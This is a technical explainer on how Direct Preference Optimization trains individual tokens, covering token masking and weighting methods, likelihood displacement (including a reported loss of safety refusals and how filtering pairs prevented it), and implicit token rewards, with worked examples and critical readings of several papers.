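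*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* fairly describes the factor as an adaptive learning rate. When the model matches the reference model on both responses, the factor is still at its starting value of 0.5. This contradicts the guide's claim that there is little gradient if the model already gives the chosen response a high probability that matches the reference model's.

Leaving some tokens out of the loss changes this factor for the tokens that remain. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* splits βΔ into r, from the retained tokens, and f, from very common ones, then drops f. The gradient changes from σ(−r − f)∇(r + f) to σ(−r)∇r. If r is 1 and f is 2, the factor rises from 0.047 to 0.27, so each retained token's contribution to the gradient is nearly six times as large.

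The case for dropping common tokens is that they make up much of each response but do little to distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. In Anthropic's dialogue pairs, 69 token types account for 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between the two responses. A frozen reward model agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time when given only these tokens, hardly better than chance, compared with 61.4% when given all the other tokens and 67.8% when given the full responses. However, the 85.9% figure counts matching words anywhere in the two responses, including shared openings, which cancel in the update anyway. Common words are also often easy to predict, so many of them already have small gradients.

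The mask improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking about 50 token types raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, from 50.4% with DPO to 53.1%. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%.

But masking only the 25 most common token types gave 48.2%, and masking the top 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. If dilution were the main problem, masking the top 25 should have helped. The mask can also remove the token that decides a pair. For Llama 3's tokenizer, one list of common types included the digits 1 to 4, any of which might be the answer to an arithmetic question.

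### Training only on uncertain tokens

Yoon and colleagues measured token gradients in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. For each token of ten sampled sentences, they computed the length of ∇ log π(y_t | c_t) over the model's parameters. In both chosen and rejected responses, most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Throughout training, tokens with lower probabilities tended to have larger gradients.

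They attribute this to the division by π in the gradient ∇π/π, which makes the gradient longer when the probability π is small. This can't be the reason at the level of logits, because ∇π also contains a factor of π that cancels the division. The remaining vector, e_a − p, has length at most √2(1 − p_a), and the measured pattern fits that bound.

Ten sentences are a small sample. The measurement also takes each response's gradient separately, before the rejected gradient is subtracted from the chosen one, so an unpredictable word in a shared opening would have a large gradient even though it contributes nothing to the DPO update.

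ConfPO trains only on tokens with below-average probability, using probability as a substitute for gradient length that takes less compute. The ConfPO paper tests this idea by training SimPO on all tokens, on only the confident half, and on only the uncertain half. In every case, the model learned to rank the training pairs correctly using the tokens it was trained on. Training on confident tokens alone brought no improvement on AlpacaEval 2 or even made the model worse, while training on uncertain tokens alone did better than training on all of them. A model can evidently enlarge the margin with tokens that don't improve its answers. In ordinary training, such tokens would also shrink the common factor that scales the updates from the useful tokens.

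| Model | SimPO | ConfPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 48.8% | 49.1% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The gains are consistent but small, since Yoon and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1.6 points for the raw win rates. Llama-3-Base's raw win rate rose much more, from 25.7% to 32.7%, but its answers also became about 50% longer.

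ConfPO trained on about 40% of the tokens at first and on 45% to 49% by the end. As a control, Yoon and colleagues trained on the same share of tokens chosen at random. The two base models then scored 23.3% and 24.0%, below ordinary SimPO, which shows that the choice of tokens matters.

Applying the selection to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama-3-Base. These gains are larger but less certain, because the DPO scores came from models that Meng and colleagues trained, so the token selection may not be the only difference between the runs.

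The selected tokens were spread about evenly over the length of the responses. If uncertainty determines how strongly the update trains a token, this even spread gives no reason to expect the largest direct gradients near the start, except at position k.

### Weighting tokens by their match in the other response

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give more weight to tokens that closely match something in the other response. They reason that whatever both answers mention is likely to address the question, much as a majority vote picks out the most common answer. Their method, OTPO, first rewrites the margin as a sum over all pairs of one chosen token i and one rejected token j:

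Δ_OT = Σ_i Σ_j Γ_ij (ρ⁺_i − ρ⁻_j)

Γ_ij is the weight of the pair, and ρ is a token's log-ratio as before. To find the weights, OTPO measures the distance M_ij between the two tokens' hidden states in the last layer. It then minimizes

Σ_ij Γ_ij M_ij + ε₁ Σ_ij Γ_ij log Γ_ij + ε₂ K(Γ)

The first term favors token pairs that are close together, and the second spreads the weight over many pairs. Each token's weight is the sum over all its pairs, and the penalty K(Γ) keeps that sum near 1, the token's weight in DPO. Finally, OTPO rescales the weights so that they add up to the length of the shorter response in both responses.

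In one example, both answers state that Paris is the capital of France, and then one discusses art while the other lists writers born there. The tokens that state the capital get weights above 1.5, while phrases such as "known for its art" get weights below 0.7.

This weighting is an odd way to find out why an annotator preferred one answer, because both named the correct capital. It also puts the most weight on tokens whose terms are likely to cancel. In a shared opening, the hidden states are identical, so the distance between matching tokens is zero and their weights tend to be high in both answers. Only the difference between the two weights stays in the loss.

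OTPO beat DPO in Li and colleagues' tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with OTPO on UltraFeedback prompts had a length-controlled win rate of 53.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.1% with DPO. In three other combinations of model and dataset, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 1.7 points. Two human judges also compared each trained Llama model with the original on 50 questions, and gave OTPO scores of 62% and 64%, compared with 46% and 50% for DPO.

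Most of the largest gain came from equalizing the total weights of the two responses, not from matching tokens. When Li and colleagues equalized only these totals and weighted all tokens within a response the same, the win rate was 52.6%, which is about 85% of the improvement over DPO. Matching tokens added only 0.8 points. Equal totals mainly counteract length bias. OTPO's answers were 17% shorter than DPO's, and its raw win rate was lower, at 47.6% against DPO's 51.5%.

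The same Llama model also got worse at grade-school mathematics. Its score on the GSM8K benchmark was 75.6% before preference training, 75.0% after DPO and 70.5% after OTPO. The score also fell to 70.4% after SamPO, which doesn't match tokens but equalizes the totals by randomly dropping tokens from the longer response.

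## Why tokens with no gradient of their own still change probability

A shared opening token contributes nothing to the DPO loss, but its probability usually still changes during training because later tokens update the network's weights. In the Australian pair, the network uses the same weights to predict "capital" after "The" as to predict "Canberra" after "is".

The later tokens also affect the opening in a second way, through activations, the internal values that a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) computes at each token. To predict "Canberra" after "The capital is", the network uses activations it computed at "The" and "capital". The gradient for "Canberra" flows back through these activations, so a training step changes how the network computes them. The prediction of "capital" also depends on the activations at "The", so it shifts too. Software that processed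 a shared opening once and stored its activations as fixed numbers would compute the correct loss but lose this part of the gradient.

### The first-order formula

Write G for the gradient of the margin, ∇Δ, which contains only terms from the first differing position k onwards. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds ηβσ(−βΔ)G to the parameters. (Here η is the learning rate alone, whereas in the previous section it included the factor βσ(−βΔ).) For a small step, the change in any quantity is the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters. So for any token u in any context c,

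change in log π(u | c) ≈ ηβσ(−βΔ) ⟨∇ log π(u | c), G⟩

The cancellation removes the shared tokens' terms from G, but u's own gradient is still in the formula. To first order, the probability of u stays the same only if the two gradients are perpendicular. The token u doesn't even have to occur in the training data. (Most developers train with the optimizer Adam or a variant of it, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, so in practice the formula is only a guide.)

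The output layer gives a concrete case. It holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and an entry's logit is the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. If only these vectors change, the differing tokens w (chosen) and l (rejected) contribute the following to the inner product in the formula:

⟨h_u, h_k⟩ · (1[u = w] − p_w − 1[u = l] + p_l)

Here h_u is the hidden state from which the network predicts u, h_k is the one from which it predicts the differing tokens, and p_w and p_l are the probabilities of w and l in u's context.

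Suppose both answers open with "Sydney is larger, but the capital is", and then the chosen answer continues with "Canberra" and the rejected one with "Sydney". If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 and "Canberra" 0.20 as the opening word, the factor in parentheses is −0.90 for the opening "Sydney". If the probabilities at position k are 0.30 for "Sydney" and 0.60 for "Canberra", the factor for the rejected "Sydney" is −1.30. With hidden states of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the opening "Sydney" loses about a third as much log-probability as the rejected one, although it is correct and has no loss term. For "capital", the factor is p_l − p_w, which is close to zero because neither city is likely at that point.

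### When the chosen response loses probability

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, apply the same reasoning to whole responses. With g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, their result amounts to

change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ηβσ(−βΔ) (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

The chosen response loses probability when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This requires g⁻ to be longer than g⁺ and to point in a similar direction. Training itself can cause this, since it tends to shrink the gradients of chosen tokens and enlarge those of rejected tokens. When Jian and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the chosen response's log-probability first rose slowly and then fell. They also measured ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ during training, and it went from positive to negative.

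A response can also gain probability without being in the data. In one experiment, researchers sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and used five correct ones as chosen responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. They left out the model's most probable answer. DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

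### Likelihood displacement with a single token

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and demonstrated it in a minimal setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with a single token indicating whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair, such as "No" preferred to "Never". These responses have no shared opening and no later tokens, so the loss acts only at position k.

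| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

Each figure is the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts. Some of the displacement was harmless, as when "yes" replaced "Yes". But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could also make it answer "Yes".

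The last row contradicts Jian and colleagues' corollary that DPO never narrows the gap between the two responses' probabilities. When "Yes" had a probability of 0.99, "No" had at most 0.01, so the gap shrank from at least 0.98 to at most 0.03. But to first order, a step can't shrink the gap between the two *log*-probabilities, because that gap grows in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖².

With free logits, as in the previous section, a step can never lower the chosen token's probability at position k. But a real network like Llama 3 computes more than 100,000 logits from a hidden state with only a few thousand dimensions, so it can't move one logit without moving others. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction W_w − W_l, the difference between the output vectors of the chosen and the rejected token. This raises the logit of every token whose output vector has a positive dot product with that direction.

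An invented example in two dimensions shows how training on "No" and "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Let the output vectors be (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0.5) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction (−1, 0.5). A step of (−1, 0.5) changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +1.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1.25, which lowers the loss, but only the logit of "Yes" rises. Training also changes the output vectors, which raises the logit of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

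The first theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that the chosen token loses more probability (or gains less) the more its vector resembles the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other probable tokens point along the difference between the two.

### A similarity score for longer responses

For longer responses, hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues treat the hidden state of every context as a free parameter and show that the chosen response's fate also depends on inner products between the hidden states of the two responses. Jian and colleagues describe this analysis as limited to single-token outputs, but its third theorem covers responses of any length. The inner products have coefficients between −2 and 2, which turned out to be mostly positive in practice. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

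CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the network predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H⁻ is the corresponding sum for the rejected response. A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen response's probability.

The score equals ⟨H⁺, H⁻ − H⁺⟩, which has the same structure as the first-order formula. The hidden states of a shared opening cancel in H⁻ − H⁺ but remain in H⁺, so the opening still affects the result. For two single-token responses, the score is always zero because both tokens follow the same context. The score therefore can't predict the "No" and "Never" results, which depend on the output vectors.

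To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in subsets with higher scores and gained log-probability in low-scoring subsets. Similarity in wording, measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other), did not predict displacement. Length strongly affects the score. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score.

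Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had each of two chat models write two answers per unsafe prompt. When one answer refused and the other complied, they marked the refusal as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

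Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented this drop. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. Training on fewer pairs might reduce displacement by itself, but results on the equal-sized subsets of UltraFeedback show that the choice of pairs matters too. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

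### Why the average log-ratio must fall

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues give a different reason to expect chosen responses to lose probability. Take the log-ratio of every possible token in some context and average them, weighting each token by its probability under the reference model. By the definition of KL divergence,

Σ_a π_ref(a | c) [log π(a | c) − log π_ref(a | c)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

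KL divergence is zero when two models make the same predictions and positive otherwise. The average log-ratio of the reference model's own tokens is the negative of this divergence, so it is zero at the start of training and negative once the predictions change. If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the first token's log-ratio is 0.47 and the second's is −0.92, so the average is −0.22. An indirect change to the predictions in a shared opening also lowers this average, though a particular word can still gain probability.

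The same identity holds for whole responses. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If it imitates them well, they are typical of what it would write, so their average log-ratio must fall too. In that case, fine-tuning has already made the chosen responses as probable as it can, and further training can only make them less probable.

Rafailov and colleagues support this with an experiment on Reddit summaries. When they fine-tuned the model first, the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the chosen responses' log-ratios stayed above zero.

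The weak step is going from the reference model's own responses to the chosen ones. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model only briefly, so it may imitate the chosen responses imperfectly, and those responses can still become more probable. The identity is certain, but it determines only an average, not which responses lose probability, how much they lose or what gains in their place.

The identity also can't explain the drop of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. If "Yes" starts at 0.99 and "No" at 0.01, DPO could move nearly all of the 0.01 to "Yes". The average log-ratio would still fall, as the identity requires, because the log-ratio of "No" would become strongly negative, but the probability of "Yes" would rise. The shared hidden state explains why training lowered it instead.

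The two explanations are mostly compatible. The identity shows that some fall is unavoidable on average, and Razin and colleagues show how a particular pair can cause a much larger one. The explanations conflict only if one treats prior fine-tuning as the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without it. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses probably makes displacement more common by leaving their probability little room to rise.

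### Nearly identical records

Fodeh and colleagues studied a task in which one improbable token can make an output wrong. Their models read a text and write a structured record of it in JSON. In one dataset, PV-Miner, the texts are messages between patients and clinicians, and the model quotes passages and assigns them categories and subcategories. In the other, SciERC, the texts are scientific, and the model extracts technical terms, the relations between them, and the mentions that refer to the same thing.

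In each pair, the chosen response is the correct record, and the rejected response is the same record with a realistic error, such as a wrong label, a missing or invented entry, or a wrong relation. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, and the rest contain errors modeled on those the fine-tuned model made on validation data. The tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up only 20.0% of the tokens in PV-Miner outputs and 13.4% in SciERC outputs, and even fewer tokens differ when the two responses differ in only one label.

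Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the correct label in the first entry a probability of only 0.4, and the pair diverges in the fifth entry. The first label belongs to the shared prefix, so DPO has no term that would correct it. Fodeh and colleagues point out this gap, and they also show that tokens can lose probability while training seems to succeed. Let δ_t be the change in a token's log-probability during an update. A chosen token j can become less probable while the margin grows, provided that

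Σ_{t≠j} δ⁺_t − Σ_t δ⁻_t > |δ⁺_j|

If a label's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.24, its log-probability drops by about 0.5. Suppose the other chosen tokens gain 0.1 in total and the rejected response loses 1.2. Those two changes add 1.3 to the margin and the label's drop subtracts 0.5, so the margin still grows by about 0.8. If the label were in the shared prefix, its drop wouldn't reduce the margin.

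Their remedy, TAB-PO, adds a supervised term for the chosen tokens about which the model is unsure:

L = −log σ(βΔ) + λ · average of −log π(y⁺_t | c⁺_t) over chosen tokens with probability below τ

In the main configuration, τ is 0.87 and both λ and β are 0.5. If ten tokens are below the threshold, each gets an upward push with a coefficient of 0.05, whether it comes before or after the point of divergence. The DPO term starts with a coefficient of 0.25 and applies only to tokens from k onwards.

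Fodeh and colleagues compared TAB-PO with DPO and five of its variants on six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model three F1 scores on PV-Miner and four on SciERC, which makes 42 comparisons with the best of the other methods. F1 combines precision and recall, and is reported here out of 100. TAB-PO scored higher in 39 comparisons, and the three where it fell short were all on finding the right passage of text. Its average lead over the best alternative was 4.1 points for categories and 5.3 for subcategories in PV-Miner, and 6.0 for relations and 7.1 for matching mentions in SciERC.

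Some of the baselines were weak. IPO reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's subcategory score from 80.1 to 3.2, which suggests its settings were unsuitable. Plain DPO often changed scores little. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the category score was 75.1 after fine-tuning, 74.8 after DPO and 80.5 after TAB-PO.

The supervised term acts on every unsure chosen token, including those after the point of divergence, so these gains don't show that the cancellation in the shared prefix was the problem. The term could help by correcting the prefix, by protecting later tokens, or simply by continuing supervised training on correct records. The ablations can't separate these effects because they include no runs that apply the term only before k, only after k, or without the preference loss.

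In the ablations, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered scores by about one point on both datasets. Raising it to 2 improved all three PV-Miner scores by one to three points, which fits the idea that the supervised term accounts for much of the improvement. Using three rejected responses per input instead of one raised the average score by 3.1 points on PV-Miner and 0.6 on SciERC.

Lowering the threshold τ to 0.25 reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's category score to 61.6, far below plain DPO's 74.8. This is puzzling because the lower threshold restricts the supervised term to very improbable tokens, which should bring the results closer to DPO's. The averaging may be responsible, because if only one token falls below the threshold, it receives the whole weight λ. The DPO run may also have used different settings. The ablation shows that the threshold affects the score, but it doesn't establish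 the reason.

DPOP, one of the five variants, is a more informative comparison. It penalizes the model when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. DPOP scored 74.9 for the same model and categories, almost the same as DPO, so preventing a fall in the response's total probability evidently wasn't enough here. TAB-PO also raises the probability of tokens that were already improbable after fine-tuning, which may explain its advantage.

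### Weakening the penalty on useful tokens

*GAW-PO* uses the first-order formula to set the penalty on each rejected token. Lowering a rejected token's probability moves the parameters against its gradient g_t⁻, which changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to −⟨g_t⁻, g⁺⟩. If the inner product is large and positive, penalizing the token also makes the chosen response less likely, so the method gives that token a smaller weight.

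For each rejected token, it computes two inner products, one with the gradient of the chosen response from the same pair and one with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score s_t. (Before adding up a chosen response's token gradients, the method scales up those of confidently predicted tokens, which would otherwise hardly count.) The weight is

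w_t = σ(−s_t / max|s|)

where the maximum is over all tokens of the rejected response. Full gradients for every token would take too much computing, so the method measures them in a small add-on network with about 160 million parameters. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run.

The ratio inside σ is between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73, and the average was 0.489. Even the most harmful rejected token receives less than three quarters of its usual penalty, and shared opening tokens keep 27% to 73% of their usual upward push. Like TAB-PO, the method therefore changes how the opening tokens are trained as well as the other tokens.

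With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, 0.97 points more than DPO. It scored highest of all the methods tested on eight of the benchmarks. Its largest gain was 4.4 points on the reasoning benchmark BBH, but it scored 3.5 points lower than DPO on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In this comparison, GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's. In a separate test, *GAW-PO* used the higher rate for both methods and varied β. The two methods behaved similarly at larger values of β, including the 0.1 used in the main comparison. The learning rate may therefore account for much of the 0.97 points.

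DPO did best at a β of about 0.02. It got worse at lower values and lost almost all of its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at 0.002, better than DPO at any β in the test.

At such a low β, Δ must reach about 1,100 to match a preference that holds nine times out of ten. In plain DPO, an equal fall in both responses' log-probabilities doesn't affect Δ. But with a weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, an equal fall of 100 reduces the weighted margin by 51. The loss then penalizes a collapse of both responses, even if the weights don't depend on gradients.

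A control experiment supports this account. At β = 0.002, giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average score of 45.73, and random weights produced 44.46. Most of the improvement therefore came from weakening the penalty on rejected responses as a whole. GAW-PO, which chooses the weights by gradient, averaged 2.09 points more than equal weights. More than half of that difference came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and equal weights scored 62.4.

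## Reading a reward for each token out of the trained model

For every token a DPO-trained model reads, we can compute an implicit token reward, which is β times the token's log-ratio. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that if the model fits the preferences perfectly, this number equals the reward the token earns plus the change the token makes in the soft value. The soft value measures how much reward the rest of the response can still bring. Models trained on real data may not reach that optimum, and researchers who have examined their token rewards disagree about how sensible those rewards are.

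### Writing as a series of choices

The derivation treats writing as a decision process. The state is the context c, the action is the next token a, and the new state is ca, the context with a added at the end. The process stops at the end marker. Each token earns a reward r(c, a), and annotators choose between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, based on each response's total reward. Because the model only adds tokens, it can't return to an earlier context, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each context, so the contexts form a tree.

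The best model maximizes the total reward minus β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, averaged over the responses it writes. This is the RLHF objective with the KL penalty split among the tokens. One can solve it by starting at the ends of the tree. In a context where the next token is the last, the model should choose the probabilities that maximize the average of

r(c, a) − β log [π(a | c) / π_ref(a | c)]

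The solution has the same form as the one for whole responses:

π_opt(a | c) = π_ref(a | c) · exp(r(c, a) / β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this solution into the expression above gives β log Z(c) for every token, so the average is also β log Z(c). This is the best average achievable from the context, and it is the context's soft value V(c).

One position earlier, a token brings its own reward and also leads to a context that has a soft value. The Bellman equation adds the two:

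Q(c, a) = r(c, a) + V(ca)

Q now takes the place of r in the solution, which gives

V(c) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | c) exp(Q(c, a) / β)

π_opt(a | c) = π_ref(a | c) · exp((Q(c, a) − V(c)) / β)

The soft value is zero after the end marker, since no rewards remain. Repeating the step back to the prompt gives the soft value of every context. Written out in full, it is β times the log of the average of exp(future reward / β) over the reference model's continuations. With a large β this is close to the average future reward, and with a small β it is close to the reward of the best continuation. (Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref(a | c) in Q, which leads to the same model.)

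Taking the logarithm of the last formula and inserting the Bellman equation gives the main result:

β log [π_opt(a | c) / π_ref(a | c)] = r(c, a) + V(ca) − V(c)

The left side is the implicit token reward. It is positive when the token's reward plus the soft value of the context after it exceeds the soft value of the context before it. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the advantage of an action.

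Adding up these rewards over a response cancels nearly all the soft values, because the V(ca) of one token is the V(c) of the next. The sum is the response's total reward minus V(x), the soft value of the prompt. V(x) is the β log Z(x) from the original derivation of DPO, and it cancels here too when the two responses are compared.

### A tree with four responses

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference model gives each option a probability of 0.5. The response AC gets a reward of 2, given at its second token, and the other three responses get 0. Let β be 1.

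After A, the soft value is log((e² + 1) / 2), or 1.434. After B it is 0, because no reward remains. At the root it is log((e^1.434 + 1) / 2), or 0.954. The implicit token rewards follow from these three values.

| Context | Token | True reward | Change in soft value | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | A | 0 | +0.479 | +0.479 |
| Root | B | 0 | −0.954 | −0.954 |
| After A | C | 2 | −1.434 | +0.566 |
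| After A | D | 0 | −1.434 | −1.434 |
| After B | C or D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token A has no reward of its own, but its implicit reward is positive because the reward of 2 is still possible after it. Token B's implicit reward is negative, even though nothing bad follows it, because it rules out the reward of 2. That reward is no longer possible after B, so neither C nor D has a negative implicit reward.

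The two rewards along AC add up to 1.046, which is 2 minus the root's soft value. The rewards along each of the other three responses add up to −0.954. The optimal model generates AC 71% of the time and each of the others about 10%.

### Rewards that lead to the same preferences

Now suppose that A earns 1 immediately, and that after A, token C earns 1 and token D earns −1. The totals are still 2 for AC and 0 for AD, so annotators have the same preferences. The soft value after A drops to 0.434, and the implicit reward of A is 1 + 0.434 − 0.954, which is 0.479 again (allowing for rounding). We therefore can't tell from the trained model whether A earned a reward itself or only made it possible for C to earn one.

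This is an example of potential-based shaping. One picks a number Φ for every context, called its potential, and changes the token rewards to

r′(c, a) = r(c, a) + Φ(ca) − Φ(c)

Shaping adds the potential Φ of a context to the reward when a response enters that context and subtracts it when the response leaves. In the example, Φ is 1 after A and zero everywhere else. If Φ is zero at the end of every response, shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt x by the same amount, −Φ(x), so it changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

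Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if shaping turns one into the other. Shaping with the soft value as the potential gives the implicit token reward. Under this reward, the soft value of every context is zero.

Their Theorem 1 says that for any reference model and any positive β, one can write every class of equivalent rewards that fits the Bradley–Terry model in the form

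r(c, a) = β log π(a | c) − β log π_ref(a | c)

Expressing rewards through a model's probabilities therefore doesn't limit which preferences DPO can represent. The theorem assumes that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end, where the soft value is zero. The reference model must also give every token a nonzero probability, as in the whole-response version.

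Truncation violates the requirement about endings. If software cuts off a response after 512 tokens, the sum of its implicit rewards includes the soft value of the unfinished text. The other response has a different soft value at its end, so the two values don't cancel. Pairs of single reasoning steps can have the same problem.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that there is a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and optimal Q-functions in this tree. They conclude that any language model is optimal for some reward, which is true even of a network with random weights. The theorem concerns which rewards a model can express, and doesn't establish that training finds the right ones.

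### What preference pairs can identify

A single pair constrains only the sum of the rewards from the first differing token onwards. For the pair AC over AD, the margin at the optimum is (0.479 + 0.566) − (0.479 − 1.434) = 2, and the reward of A cancels. With a margin of 2, annotators prefer AC 88% of the time.

Suppose a model with free logits trains on many such judgments and no other pairs. It learns to write C after A with a probability of 0.88, which is correct. But it still begins with A only half the time, although A has a higher soft value than B (1.434 compared with 0). It therefore writes AC 44% of the time instead of 71%. The data can't correct this, because the judgments would be the same if BC had a reward of 10.

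The pair AC over BC does train the first choice. Its margin is also 2, but four token rewards can contribute to it, and infinitely many combinations of them give that margin. If training starts at the reference model and takes small steps on free logits, it ends with +0.45 for A, +0.24 for C after A, −0.85 for B and −0.46 for C after B. These rewards give the correct margin but divide it wrongly among the tokens. After B, token C is exactly as good as D, yet it gets a penalty because it occurs in the rejected response.

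Preferences that cover all responses fix the split at the optimum. For the small tree, three comparisons are enough: AC with AD, AC with BC, and BC with BD. Together they determine the differences between all four totals, and these differences determine how probable each response should be. The probabilities of the responses in turn determine the probability of every token in every context, and hence its log-ratio. (The true rewards behind these log-ratios remain unknown, because shaping can still move them.)

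Real datasets come nowhere near this coverage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has about 61,000 pairs.

Training a finite network on such data may not produce the correct split. The data contains no comparisons for most contexts, so the token rewards there depend on how the network generalizes. It can generalize well, for example by penalizing a new wrong number after training on many pairs in which wrong numbers were rejected. It can also assign rewards that the data doesn't support, such as the log-ratio of +0.20 for the shared opening word "The" in the earlier example about Australia's capital.

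### Errors in a summary

Rafailov and colleagues looked for sensible token rewards in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, the writer of a post had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in a job interview, was offered $38,000, and asked whether to negotiate. A correct summary gives the offer as "38k" and mentions an entry-level position. The researchers changed "38k" to "250k" and the job to a "management position", then colored each token by its implicit reward.

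The wrong salary and the wrong position both had low rewards, while the other tokens had about the same rewards as in the correct summary. The theory predicts this pattern. An error lowers the soft value where it occurs, and later tokens are measured against that lower value, just as C and D have a reward of zero after B. The second error also has a low reward because it makes the summary worse again.

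Two more examples gave similar results. In a summary of a post about shin splints, the low rewards fell on the invented detail "busted knee". In a summary of a post about video cameras, they fell on "iPhone".

Rafailov and colleagues describe these observations as qualitative and call for a larger study. Three hand-made examples can't show how often the rewards are right, and there is another possible explanation for them, because each inserted error is also a surprising word. If DPO made the model more confident in general, it would lower the probability of most surprising words, whether true or false. Inserting surprising but accurate words would help separate the two explanations.

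The paper also tests the theory through beam search, which keeps several of the most probable unfinished responses at each step. If a DPO model is optimal, the most probable unfinished response also has the best combination of reward so far, reference log-probability and soft value. On 256 test posts, a search with five beams raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. These results are evidence about the sums of token rewards, and a model could get the sums right while dividing them poorly among the tokens.

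### Line breaks and missed numbers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a less favorable example in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They computed implicit rewards for a correct and an incorrect answer to a grade-school mathematics problem. Line breaks got large rewards in both answers, while important numbers such as "$7" and "$133" got little. The reward for "$135", which was wrong, did not stand out either.

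A small reward may be appropriate for the correct numbers. A probability can't exceed 1, so an implicit token reward can't exceed −β log π_ref(a | c). If the reference model already gives "$133" a probability of 0.98 because the preceding calculation leads there, the reward is at most about 0.02β, however important the number is. The answer may have determined the result earlier, when it set up the calculation. A line break, by contrast, is often a choice between continuing a step and starting a new one.

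Negative rewards have no such limit, so the neglect of "$135" is stronger evidence of a bad split. But an earlier mistake could still have made the wrong number inevitable.

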